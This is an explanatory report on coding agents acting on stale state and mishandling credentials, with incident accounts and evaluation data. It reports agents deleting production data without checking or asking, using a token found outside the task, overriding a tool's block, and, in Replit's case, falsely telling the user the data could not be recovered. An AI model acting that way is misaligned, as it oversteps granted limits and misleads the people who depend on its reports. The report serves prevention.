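# State verification and secret handling in autonomous coding agents

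## What a coding agent remembers and what it can reach

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that reads and writes files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A developer describes a bug or a new feature in plain language. The agent then searches the project, edits the code, runs the tests and, if its permissions allow, changes databases and cloud systems. Because it has this access, the agent has to act on the current state of those systems rather than an old description of them, and it has to use passwords and keys without leaving copies in its files.

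How much state verification and secret handling matter depends on what the agent may do alone. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding tools into six levels, from L0, where the tool suggests the next line, to L5, where it starts maintenance work unprompted. The security risks first change at L3, where the tool begins to run commands and a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4, a person reviews only the finished outcome, when a flaw may already have reached shared systems. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same agent can be at L2 while a developer approves each edit and at L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

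### One working session

The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, runs the model's commands, asks for permissions and stores its files. It also assembles the context, the text available to the model at a given moment. Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic documents it closely. Its parts are the same as those in the general architecture for coding agents that Jha and colleagues describe.

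Before the developer types anything, the harness loads the project's instruction file into the context. In this file, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, people write build commands, conventions and rules. The harness also loads notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. These notes have an index, MEMORY.md, and Anthropic limits the automatic load to its first 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first. The longer notes stay on disk until the agent opens them.

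Suppose the developer then asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run the test suite. The harness checks the request against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and according to Anthropic's glossary, the first match decides. An allow rule is a stored permission that lets the agent run a command again without asking. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews most actions in the developer's place and blocks the risky ones. As a result, many commands run without human review.

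The harness runs the agent's commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the developer has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent can also access the cloud account.

The command's output then enters the context, the model uses it to produce the next tool call, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times. Meanwhile, the harness saves every message, tool call and result to a transcript file, which it reads when the developer resumes the session.

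Mistakes in files are fairly easy to undo. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the developer can quickly restore a function that the agent deleted by mistake. The snapshots can miss files changed by shell commands. They also do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems, so they cannot restore a deleted database table.

### Where an agent gets its facts

Before an agent changes a system, it needs to know facts such as which database the application uses, whether a server is still running, or what a column contains. It can query the system for its live state, which is what the system currently reports about itself, or rely on recorded state, which is the information about the system in a note, document, memory or state file. A record is stale if it was true when written but no longer matches the system. Recorded state comes in several forms, which go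 stale in different ways.

Training is the agent's oldest source of information. It supplies general knowledge, such as how a database engine works or which options a command accepts, but only up to where the training data ends. If a later release renamed an option, the model may still produce the old name. Training normally provides nothing about a company's private systems, so the model fills the gap by guessing what is usual.

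People have to keep instruction files up to date. Anthropic recommends concrete entries, such as a line saying which folder contains the API handlers, but that line becomes wrong if somebody moves the folder. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for instructions naming files or commands that do not exist, and for instruction files that contradict each other. A search of the project can find these errors, but it cannot confirm whether staging and production use separate databases, so a wrong line about that can remain in the file for years.

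Memory files have the same weakness and get less supervision, since the agent writes them. Claude Code's notes cover the user's preferences, corrections, pointers to outside information, and ongoing work, deadlines and decisions. The agent is meant to skip anything it could derive from the code, which saves space but means the notes collect only facts that no file in the project can confirm. The harness timestamps many of these notes, which shows how old they are but not whether they are true. All working copies of a repository on one machine share one memory directory, so a note the agent made on an experimental branch can turn up in work on the main one.

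GitHub has gone furthest in building a check into the memory itself. GitHub (2026) named outdated, incorrect and maliciously planted memories as its biggest concern in designing Copilot's memory. Copilot stores each fact about a repository with citations to the code that supports it, compares those citations with the current branch before using the fact, and deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. It needs the comparison because, as GitHub acknowledges, it can pick up facts from proposed changes that the team closed without merging. But the check covers only the code. A configuration file on the current branch may name one database server while the running application, deployed last month, still connects to another.

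Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* advises developers to keep durable information in persistent memory and leave temporary task status out. This is sound advice, because a note like "the migration is half done" probably goes out of date fastest. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex's memory feature is off by default. When it is on, Codex writes its notes in the background after a session has been idle for a while, so a new session may start before Codex has saved any notes from the last one.

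Output from earlier in the same session is often more trustworthy than a note, but it can still be wrong an hour later. When a developer switches Git branches mid-session, the agent can read the new branch's files, but the conversation still contains everything the agent had established about the old ones. Claude Code inserts a notice when a file that the agent has read changes on disk. Anthropic describes that notice for files, and a colleague's change to a database row triggers no comparable notice. A resumed session can contain even older output, because the harness restores last week's command output to the context in the same form as output from a minute ago.

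When a long session nears the context limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Anthropic's harness then reloads the main instruction file from disk and re-reads up to five of the files that the agent worked with, choosing the most recently modified. For a file over 5,000 tokens (a token is a few characters of text), it restores only the path. It does not repeat queries to a database or a cloud provider in this step, so the agent keeps what it learned from them only if the summary includes it, and the summary can drop qualifiers such as "probably".

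Some tools keep their own records. Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from text descriptions, maintains a state file that links each description to the resource it produced. If a colleague deletes a server through the provider's website, the file still lists the server until Terraform next queries the provider. If the state file is missing or comes from the wrong machine, Terraform has no record of existing resources that people depend on, which is more dangerous.

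The remaining source is the live system. From here on, a "check" means reading live state, or the current authoritative source, to confirm a fact before or after an action. Another process can change the system a second after a check, and the result applies only to the system the agent read. An agent connected to the test database by mistake gets accurate facts about the wrong system.

### What a secret is, and where secrets live

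Reading live state usually requires permission, which usually takes the form of a secret. A secret, or credential, is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, private key, access token or API key (a string that a program sends to an online service to gain access). The service usually checks only that the value is valid, not who sent it. A stranger who copies a key out of a log file therefore has the same access as the engineer who created it, and so does an agent that finds the key in a folder while working on something unrelated. Some services accept a key only from certain network addresses, but many keys have no such restriction.

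A credential's scope and expiry limit the harm it can do. Scope is the set of systems and actions that the credential permits, and expiry is the time after which the service refuses it. Losing a token that can read one database for an hour does much less harm than losing an administrator's key with no expiry date, which works until somebody cancels it. Scope matters as much for honest mistakes as for theft, because an agent with a read-only credential cannot delete a table even if its notes are out of date.

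Developers usually keep secrets in environment variables, .env files or secret managers. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program at startup, and that program normally passes it on to any programs it launches. If a developer starts an agent from a terminal that holds a database password in such a variable, the agent's commands may well receive the password too. Codex has a setting that limits which variables are passed on, and OpenAI's *Config basics* gives an example that forwards only two harmless variables to the commands Codex runs. A .env file is a plain text file of names and values, typically in the project folder, which an application loads as environment variables at startup. An agent can open it there like any source file unless a permission rule forbids it. A secret manager is a separate service that stores secrets in encrypted form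 and releases them to programs that prove their identity. It protects a secret in storage, but not after a program has fetched and printed it.

People often forget that Git history and tool configuration files can also contain secrets. Git, which most teams use to track changes to code, keeps every committed version of a file, so a password remains in the history after a developer deletes it. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) configuration file, such as .mcp.json, lists the outside tools an agent can use through that protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and may contain the credentials those tools need.

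*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found MCP configuration in 1,063 of 2,660 public GitHub repositories with an assembled agent setup, about 40%. The search favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, so the share among ordinary projects is likely lower.

The agent also has its own login credentials. Claude Code can store them in a file called .credentials.json in its home directory. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex stores them in either the file auth.json or the operating system's keychain.

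### How a check can leak a password

Suppose a memory file from June records that nothing uses the table `orders_old`. In October a developer asks the agent to remove unused tables. The note may be stale and the deletion has no undo, so the agent should first find out when the application last wrote to the table. It runs a query with psql, the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database:

```
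psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT max(created_at) FROM orders_old"
```

`DATABASE_URL` is an environment variable that contains the database's address, user name and password. The command contains only the variable's name, for which the shell substitutes the value at the moment of running, and if all goes well the transcript receives the name and a date. But suppose the connection fails. An obvious next step is to look at the address:

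```
echo "$DATABASE_URL"
postgres://shop_admin:EXAMPLE-PASSWORD@db.example.com/shop
```

The second line is the output. It puts the password in the context, which is sent to the model's provider, and in the transcript on the developer's disk. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a .env file or a command prints a credential, the harness writes the value to the session's transcript. If the agent had skipped the check, the password would have stayed out of the transcript, but the agent would have deleted a table based on a four-month-old note.

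How long the copy lasts depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code's transcripts are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The harness deletes them after 30 days by default, but it keeps sessions last continued in the Claude Desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. A developer can shorten the 30 days to one or switch the transcripts off. Willison (2025), who had 379MB of these files, called the deletion a "nasty default" and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. His objection is reasonable because transcripts are a good record of what an agent did. Codex writes a similar file for each session, and *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends those files for debugging and audits for the same reason.

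Memory files last longer. Claude Code's cleanup skips them, so if the agent copies the connection string into a note about how to reach the database, the note stays until a person or the agent removes it. Codex replaces secrets with a placeholder in the memory fields it generates, but OpenAI still tells users not to store secrets there and to review the files before sharing them.

The provider also holds a copy. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers and for consumers who do not let the company train on their data, and five years for consumers who do. Some business customers can arrange for no retention. Deleting the transcript from the laptop does not delete the provider's copy, and the password keeps working until someone changes it.

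## Incidents in which agents acted on a wrong picture of the system

The `orders_old` table was an invented example, but developers have lost real databases in much the same way. In most of the cases below, an agent acted on a false belief about a system that a short query would have corrected. The accounts come mainly from the people who lost the data, sometimes with a statement from the company that hosted it. They are fairly reliable about what the agent ran and what it deleted, but much less reliable about why the agent acted as it did.

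### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a database on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted that database and the servers and network around it. Grigorev published a timeline of the night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds several details.

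The loss turns on Terraform's state file, the record that links each description to a real resource. For a database on AWS, the link is the identifier that AWS assigned to it. In simplified form, an entry looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "name": "courses",
  "attributes": { "id": "courses-production" }
}
```

Three commands depend on this file. `terraform plan` queries AWS about the resources in the file, compares them with the configuration and prints the changes it would make. `terraform apply` makes the changes. `terraform destroy` deletes the resources in the file. Terraform does not search the AWS account for resources missing from the file, so with an empty state file it plans to build everything again, even if it is all already running. If the file lists production resources, `destroy` deletes them, even if the developer and the agent have been discussing something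 else. By default, Terraform keeps the file in the project folder on the developer's machine.

Grigorev wanted to move a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also recently changed computers. He assumed the state file was in S3, Amazon's shared file storage, but it was still on the old machine.

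At about 10 pm the agent ran `terraform plan`, which listed about a hundred resources to create. The plan reflected the false belief that no infrastructure existed yet. Grigorev had expected five or six resources and noticed the discrepancy, but he had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent began running `terraform apply` while he was still thinking about the number. He stopped it after it had created some duplicate resources.

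Grigorev then told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find and delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list before deleting anything. This was sensible because the tool reads the live account. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied it across and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev did not see that this replaced the state file in the working folder with the production one.

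The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish the job, since Terraform had created the duplicates. That reasoning would have been correct before the archive arrived, when the state file listed the new resources, but now the command covered the whole course platform. Grigorev found the proposal logical and let the agent run the command. His timeline mentions Terraform's auto-approve option, which skips the typed "yes" that Terraform otherwise requires before deleting anything. Running `terraform state list`, which prints the names of the resources in the state file, would have shown the production database in about a second.

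The command removed the database, the private network, the application servers, the load balancers and the gateway machine that administrators connect through. It also removed the automated snapshots, which Grigorev had relied on as his backups. The AWS console showed that a backup had run at 2 am, but he could not open it. Around midnight he filed a support ticket, then upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. He received an answer roughly 40 minutes later. AWS still held a snapshot that was not visible in his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored `courses_answer` table had 1,943,200 rows.

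"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had delegated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to the agent, relied on backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that he does not blame Claude. Working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows what that does. He thinks the mistake was mentioning the archive before confirming that the cleanup was finished.

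This is a little generous to the agent, which had unpacked the archive itself and so had better information than Grigorev about which state file was in the folder. His two accounts also differ on what the agent wrote before the deletion. In one, it said it could not remove the remaining resources individually, and in the other, it called doing so boring. He was probably quoting from memory in at least one of them, so the agent's stated reason is less certain than the sequence of commands.

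He has since moved the state file to S3, set up backups outside Terraform's control, and gone back to reviewing every plan and running the commands himself.

### PocketOS and the production volume

PocketOS makes booking and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the loss of its production database to 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database with one request to Railway, the company that hosted it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Some retellings differ from Crane's account on what the agent was doing and what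 PocketOS lost.

Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, but Crane describes a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where a team tries out changes before release. The provider's statement, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is consistent with Crane's version. It describes an agent that found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume while trying to fix something unrelated. So the agent was working on a staging task and reached production through the token.

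The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a disk that Railway attaches to a service. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent's request identified the volume only by an ID, a string of letters and digits that did not include an environment name. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

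The agent apparently believed that the volume belonged only to staging, most likely because it was working in staging and had encountered the problem there. But the volume held production data. Looking up which environment and service used that ID before sending the request would have shown this.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported, and Railway's statement also describes a full recovery. This supersedes Jacobs's account, which described the data added since the last available backup as permanently lost. Jacobs's description matched what Crane knew when he wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild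 their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. These accounts can both be true, since PocketOS had no usable recent backup of its own and had to wait for Railway's staff to find one.

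Their dispute about tokens matters more to anyone who uses Railway. Crane complained that every Railway token effectively gives administrator access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a token for one project and one environment, but concedes that the token page did not make the choice obvious. The token in this case covered the whole account. The narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works, and he mentions limits on particular operations only for OAuth, the method by which outside applications get a user's permission. So even if PocketOS had created a token limited to production for managing domains, that token might still have been able to delete the volume.

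### What the "confession" can prove

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane published the answer as a confession, and Jacobs treated it as a post-mortem that made clear what had gone wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautioned readers about the details because some came from the chatbot.

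The caution is justified because, when the developer asks why, the model composes an explanation that fits the text in its context, which includes the commands, the project's rules, the result and the developer's complaint. It has no record of the computation that selected the earlier command, apart from any reasoning it wrote out at the time, so it would probably give a similar explanation if the real cause had been different. For instance, the agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to, in which case it did not "guess" anything. The wording also suggests that the explanation was fitted to the text, because the answer opens with a rule against guessing, in capitals and quotation marks, and then describes each failure as a breach of a rule.

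Railway confirms what the agent wrote about the request and the production volume. Checking whether the agent looked up the ID or opened the documentation requires the transcript.

### Databases and folders mistaken for disposable ones

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online coding service. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period in which he had forbidden changes. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data that he could still recover. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

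On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the production database of a personal website, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it repair the schema, the definition of the tables and their columns. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema, and supplied the production database's address as the "shadow database", which the command uses as scratch space.

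Prisma, a widely used database tool, uses a scratch copy called a shadow database to work out what the real database should look like. At the start of every run, it empties the shadow database without asking, then replays the project's migrations, the files that record each past change to the schema. Will Madden, who works at Prisma, explains the risk in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often forbid that, so developers enter an address for it by hand.

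Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian trade-press report based on the developer's Reddit post, writes that the reset hit all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The migrations folder was out of date and had no definitions for the tables `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so those two disappeared altogether, while Prisma rebuilt others without their contents. The developer later recovered or recreated most of the material from backups and other sources.

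The agent treated the address as that of a disposable database. Counting the rows there, or comparing the address with the one the website used, would have shown that it was not. The agent may also have known which database it was and misunderstood the option. In that case a row count would not have helped, and the agent needed Prisma's documentation, which warns against using the same address for both purposes.

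Madden describes another case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's .env file pointed at production, and Prisma did not check for this. Prisma blocked a risky command from running unattended, but its error message included the option to override the block, and the agent used it. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has neither a reset command nor a shadow database, so he has a reason to blame the old design. His description of how that design works is still useful, and it reflects poorly on his own product.

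In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, reported that Codex had deleted their files. OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model had tried to use `$HOME`, which holds the path to the user's home folder, for a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home folder. Printing the variable just before the deletion would have shown where it pointed.

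*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects other reports about the same model. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when the agent ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted. Such tests often create and delete data, which is harmless in a test database. In every report Vaughan found, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, which would have limited the files and networks the agent could reach.

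OpenAI had seen related behaviour in testing. In one simulation, a user authorised the deletion of three specific virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed their working copies of the code. The model's check of live state had correctly shown that the named machines were not there, but this did not prevent the harm because the model then chose different targets.

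### The agent's error and the missing safeguards

Writers on these cases disagree about who is to blame, and most have an interest in the answer. Crane, whose company lost its data, blames Cursor and Railway. Madden calls such losses tool failures. Railway's statement makes an admission about its API and recommends the company's own agent products. Grigorev blames himself and gains nothing by doing so.

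The PocketOS loss required both the agent's false belief and the immediate deletion of the volume. Railway's API deleted volumes at once, although the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so Crane could have reversed an identical mistake made a week later. Even under the old rules and with the same token, an agent that had looked up the volume's environment would have done no harm.

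In both incidents, small errors did more damage because development and production were not separated. Grigorev, who works alone, managed both in a single Terraform state, so one `destroy` applied to both. If he had taken Claude's advice to start a separate project, he would have had no reason to use the production state file when working on the new website. In the July incident, the agent worked directly on the production database with permission to change anything. With a narrower credential, the database would have rejected the command.

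Neither owner expected the deletion to remove his backups too. Grigorev did not know that AWS deletes a database's automated snapshots along with the database, and Crane found that Railway's volume backups were deleted with the volume. Both men got their data back because the provider had kept a copy they could not see. They could not have known this in advance, so their recoveries are weak evidence that another customer would get data back.

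These safeguards limit the damage from a wrong belief but don't correct it. With full separation, the PocketOS agent would have deleted a staging volume to fix a credential problem, which is still a bad repair. With a proper scratch database, the July agent would have lost no data but would still have worked from migrations that lacked two of the site's tables.

### From incidents to rates

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. Adversa AI, a security vendor, counted nine public incidents in the fourteen months to July 2026, and estimated that users had turned off the guardrails in perhaps half of them. Calculating a rate would require the total number of losses, including those never made public, and the number of sessions in which an agent could have caused one, but neither figure is public. Dramatic losses are also more likely to reach the press than a dropped test table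 that somebody quickly restores.

Developers publish some measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compares four models on avoiding accidental destructive actions. It also reports a harder test in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session while preserving simulated user edits. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

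| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Undoes its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The improvement is large, but 0.57 is a poor score for a tool that works in the same folder as its user. The situation resembles Grigorev's cleanup, in which the agent had to remove what it had made and leave everything else alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on avoidance and almost zero on the harder test, so relying on a single measure can be misleading.

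OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI plants user changes and data where the agent could overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. This combined score is more informative, because an agent can avoid overwriting anything by failing to do the task. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may explain some of the drop in avoidance.

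The tests behind Sol's score of 0.83 contain planted conflicts, which are rare in ordinary sessions, so the score does not mean that Sol destroys data in 17% of ordinary sessions. The tests also concern overwritten work, which is closer to the deleted home folders than to a misidentified volume. More generally, the same card reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it describes the absolute rates as low.

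According to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *Claude Code*, Anthropic took transcripts in which an agent had done something destructive, had models continue from that point, and used another model to judge whether the new action was destructive. In transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, Opus 4.6 acted destructively again about 40% of the time and Mythos Preview about 15%. Elsewhere the summary gives 40–48% and 18–25%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Mythos Preview's rate is clearly lower in both versions. Because the test used only moments where an agent had already acted destructively, the percentages are useful for comparing models but can't show how often they act destructively in normal work.

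The most recent figures cover ordinary tasks and do not measure destructive actions separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra "significantly less likely" than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. Those actions include data loss, unauthorised purchases and circumvented controls. Astra is probably the safer of the two, but these results do not show how often an agent with a production password would delete a database.

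## Choosing which remembered facts to check before an action

A short query would have prevented most of the losses described above, but the right query is easier to identify afterwards. An agent about to run a command may be relying on dozens of remembered facts, such as where the tests are, which server the application uses and what a colleague asked everyone to leave alone. Checking all of them takes time and fills the context with output, so the agent has to choose. In experiments, it often leaves the decisive fact unchecked.

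### How agents spend a limited number of checks

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models the role of a growth agent at an invented software company. The agent inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions, each linked to the record it came from. It learns that product use is falling and a competitor has cut prices, and it chooses among five responses. Before choosing, it may read the source records of two memories.

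One memory describes a past discount promotion that brought in 31% more new accounts, but renewals fell by 12 points. The memory includes advice not to repeat the promotion. In half of the episodes, a later record withdraws this advice. The archive returns that record to any agent that asks for the memory's source, so a single check reveals the change. The competitor then cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent decides whether to offer one.

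Nakayashiki ran 1,800 episodes with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the six memories contained a warning, the agents asked for that memory's source in 20.1% of episodes, compared with the 33.3% expected from picking two memories at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, the share rose to 66.9%. The experiment does not show why, but wording a warning as a settled conclusion seems to discourage agents from checking it.

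When the warning was stale, the agents followed it anyway in 116 of 150 episodes (77.3%), each time without reading the source. They decided correctly in all 32 episodes where they read the source and in 2 of the 118 where they didn't.

In one published episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to send new users more messages inside the product and used both of its checks on memories that supported this plan. It rejected a discount partly because of the damage to renewals, a claim it took from the memory it had not checked.

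The agents here only avoided an option that had become acceptable, whereas the errors in the incidents were destructive. A coding agent would make the same mistake if it spent an afternoon on a workaround because of a note against upgrading a library, when the bug behind the note had been fixed months before.

Nakayashiki then kept the budget at two checks but replaced one of the agent's chosen checks with a check of the warning's source. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150. When the warning was still valid, the same substitution changed the result by less than one percentage point, so the gain came from what the record contained. A repeat with new wording gave 38 and 147 correct decisions. A purchasing scenario gave 38 and 130, or 36 and 146 after Nakayashiki corrected a contradictory deadline in the text. Across ten more models, correct decisions rose from 92 to 247 of 250.

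These gains are the most that better choices could achieve, because the experimenter knew which memory was stale and a working agent does not. The models also differed widely in the first run, where Opus 5 never read the source of the stale warning in its 25 episodes and Sonnet 5 read it in 19. But Sonnet 5 missed it 64% of the time in a later run, so ranking the models from one run would be unreliable.

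The agents checked the warning's source far more often when their budget allowed more checks. They chose it in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. They usually checked the warning if they had enough checks, but they left it until late. A coding agent seldom has a fixed limit on its queries, but one that makes only a query or two before acting is in much the same position as an agent with a budget of one or two checks.

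### A one-sentence rule, and why dates did not help

A simple instruction worked about as well as having the experimenter choose which record to check. In a version with three warnings, one of them stale, Nakayashiki told the agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit or prohibition on an option under consideration. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150, compared with 149 when the experimenter chose the record. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

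The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. With two checks and three warnings, an agent that followed the rule and picked warnings at random would have found the stale warning two times in three. With only one check, agents using the rule found it in 43.7% of episodes, against 33% by chance, and two of the six models did worse than chance. The stale warning also applied to the most tempting option, so a rule about warnings led agents to it. The rule would help less in a project with forty prohibitions, most of them still valid. It is still worth adding to an instruction file because it takes up only one line.

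Dates were less useful. Nakayashiki showed some agents the date of the latest source record beside each memory. These agents chose the stale warning 4.0 points less often than agents who saw no dates, with a 95% interval from 11.3 points less to 3.3 points more. The result is inconclusive and covers one wording in one scenario, but it suggests that timestamps alone will not lead an agent to the right note. Three of the six memories had newer records, and the dates did not show which change mattered to the decision.

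### When the correction is already in the context

Nakayashiki's agents nearly always used the newer record once they had read it, but the archive had labelled that record as current. Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves that a new fact cancels an old one.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios from everyday conversations with an assistant. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The second message never mentions cycling, but it should change the answer to a question about commuting. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The tests date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

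Scores depended heavily on how the user phrased the question. When asked directly whether the old fact still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% if the new message concerned the same subject and 69% if the link was indirect. When the user assumed the old fact still held, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, its scores fell to 30% and 14%. Developers often phrase requests this way. "Nothing uses `orders_old` any more, so drop it" combines an instruction with a claim about the database, and the agent should check the claim.

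A better memory system did not necessarily help the model. One such system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, but the model still answered 99% of those cases wrongly. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that identifies which old entries are invalid when new information arrives. It raised the score of GPT-4o mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

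A stale memory can be worse than none. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had models cross a grid of ice with lethal holes. They gave each model a memory entry for every one of the 64 squares, then changed some of the squares. The models could see the current map throughout. When the changed squares were clustered, GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4% of episodes with the stale entries and 28.0% with no memory. With a filter that compared the entries with the map and removed those classified as out of date, it fell in 31.6% of episodes.

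Stale memory did less harm to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 died in 49.6% of episodes with stale memory and 30.0% without it, while Qwen3.6-Plus died in 12.0% and 8.0%. A grid game is very different from a cloud account, but the result is consistent with the one from *STALE*. If a check contradicts a note, the agent should correct or remove the note, because a model that can see both versions may still act on the old one.

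### When a check is worth its cost

Nakayashiki's agents were given their two checks, but an agent at work also has to decide whether to check at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent cannot decide this from the note alone. Its example is a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably send some printed documents there but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address, its age and its source are the same in both cases, and only the consequences of a mistake differ.

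Their central point is that a check has value only if its result can change what the agent does. To work out when that happens, they use five quantities:

- p is the chance that the record is wrong.
- r is the reliability of the check, meaning how often it gives the right answer.
- c is the cost of the check.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of not acting.
- θ (theta) is the cost of acting on a wrong record.

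Suppose p is 0.1, r is 0.95, c is 0.05 and κ is 1. If the agent acts at once, it is wrong one time in ten, so its average loss is 0.1θ. If it holds back, its loss is always 1.

The third option is to check first and act only if the check confirms the record. In 1,000 such decisions, the record is right 900 times and wrong 100 times. The check confirms 855 of the right records and wrongly contradicts 45. It contradicts 95 of the wrong records and wrongly confirms 5. The agent therefore holds back 140 times and acts wrongly 5 times. With a loss of 0.05 for each check, 1 for holding back and θ for a wrong action, the average loss per decision is 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.005θ, or 0.19 + 0.005θ.

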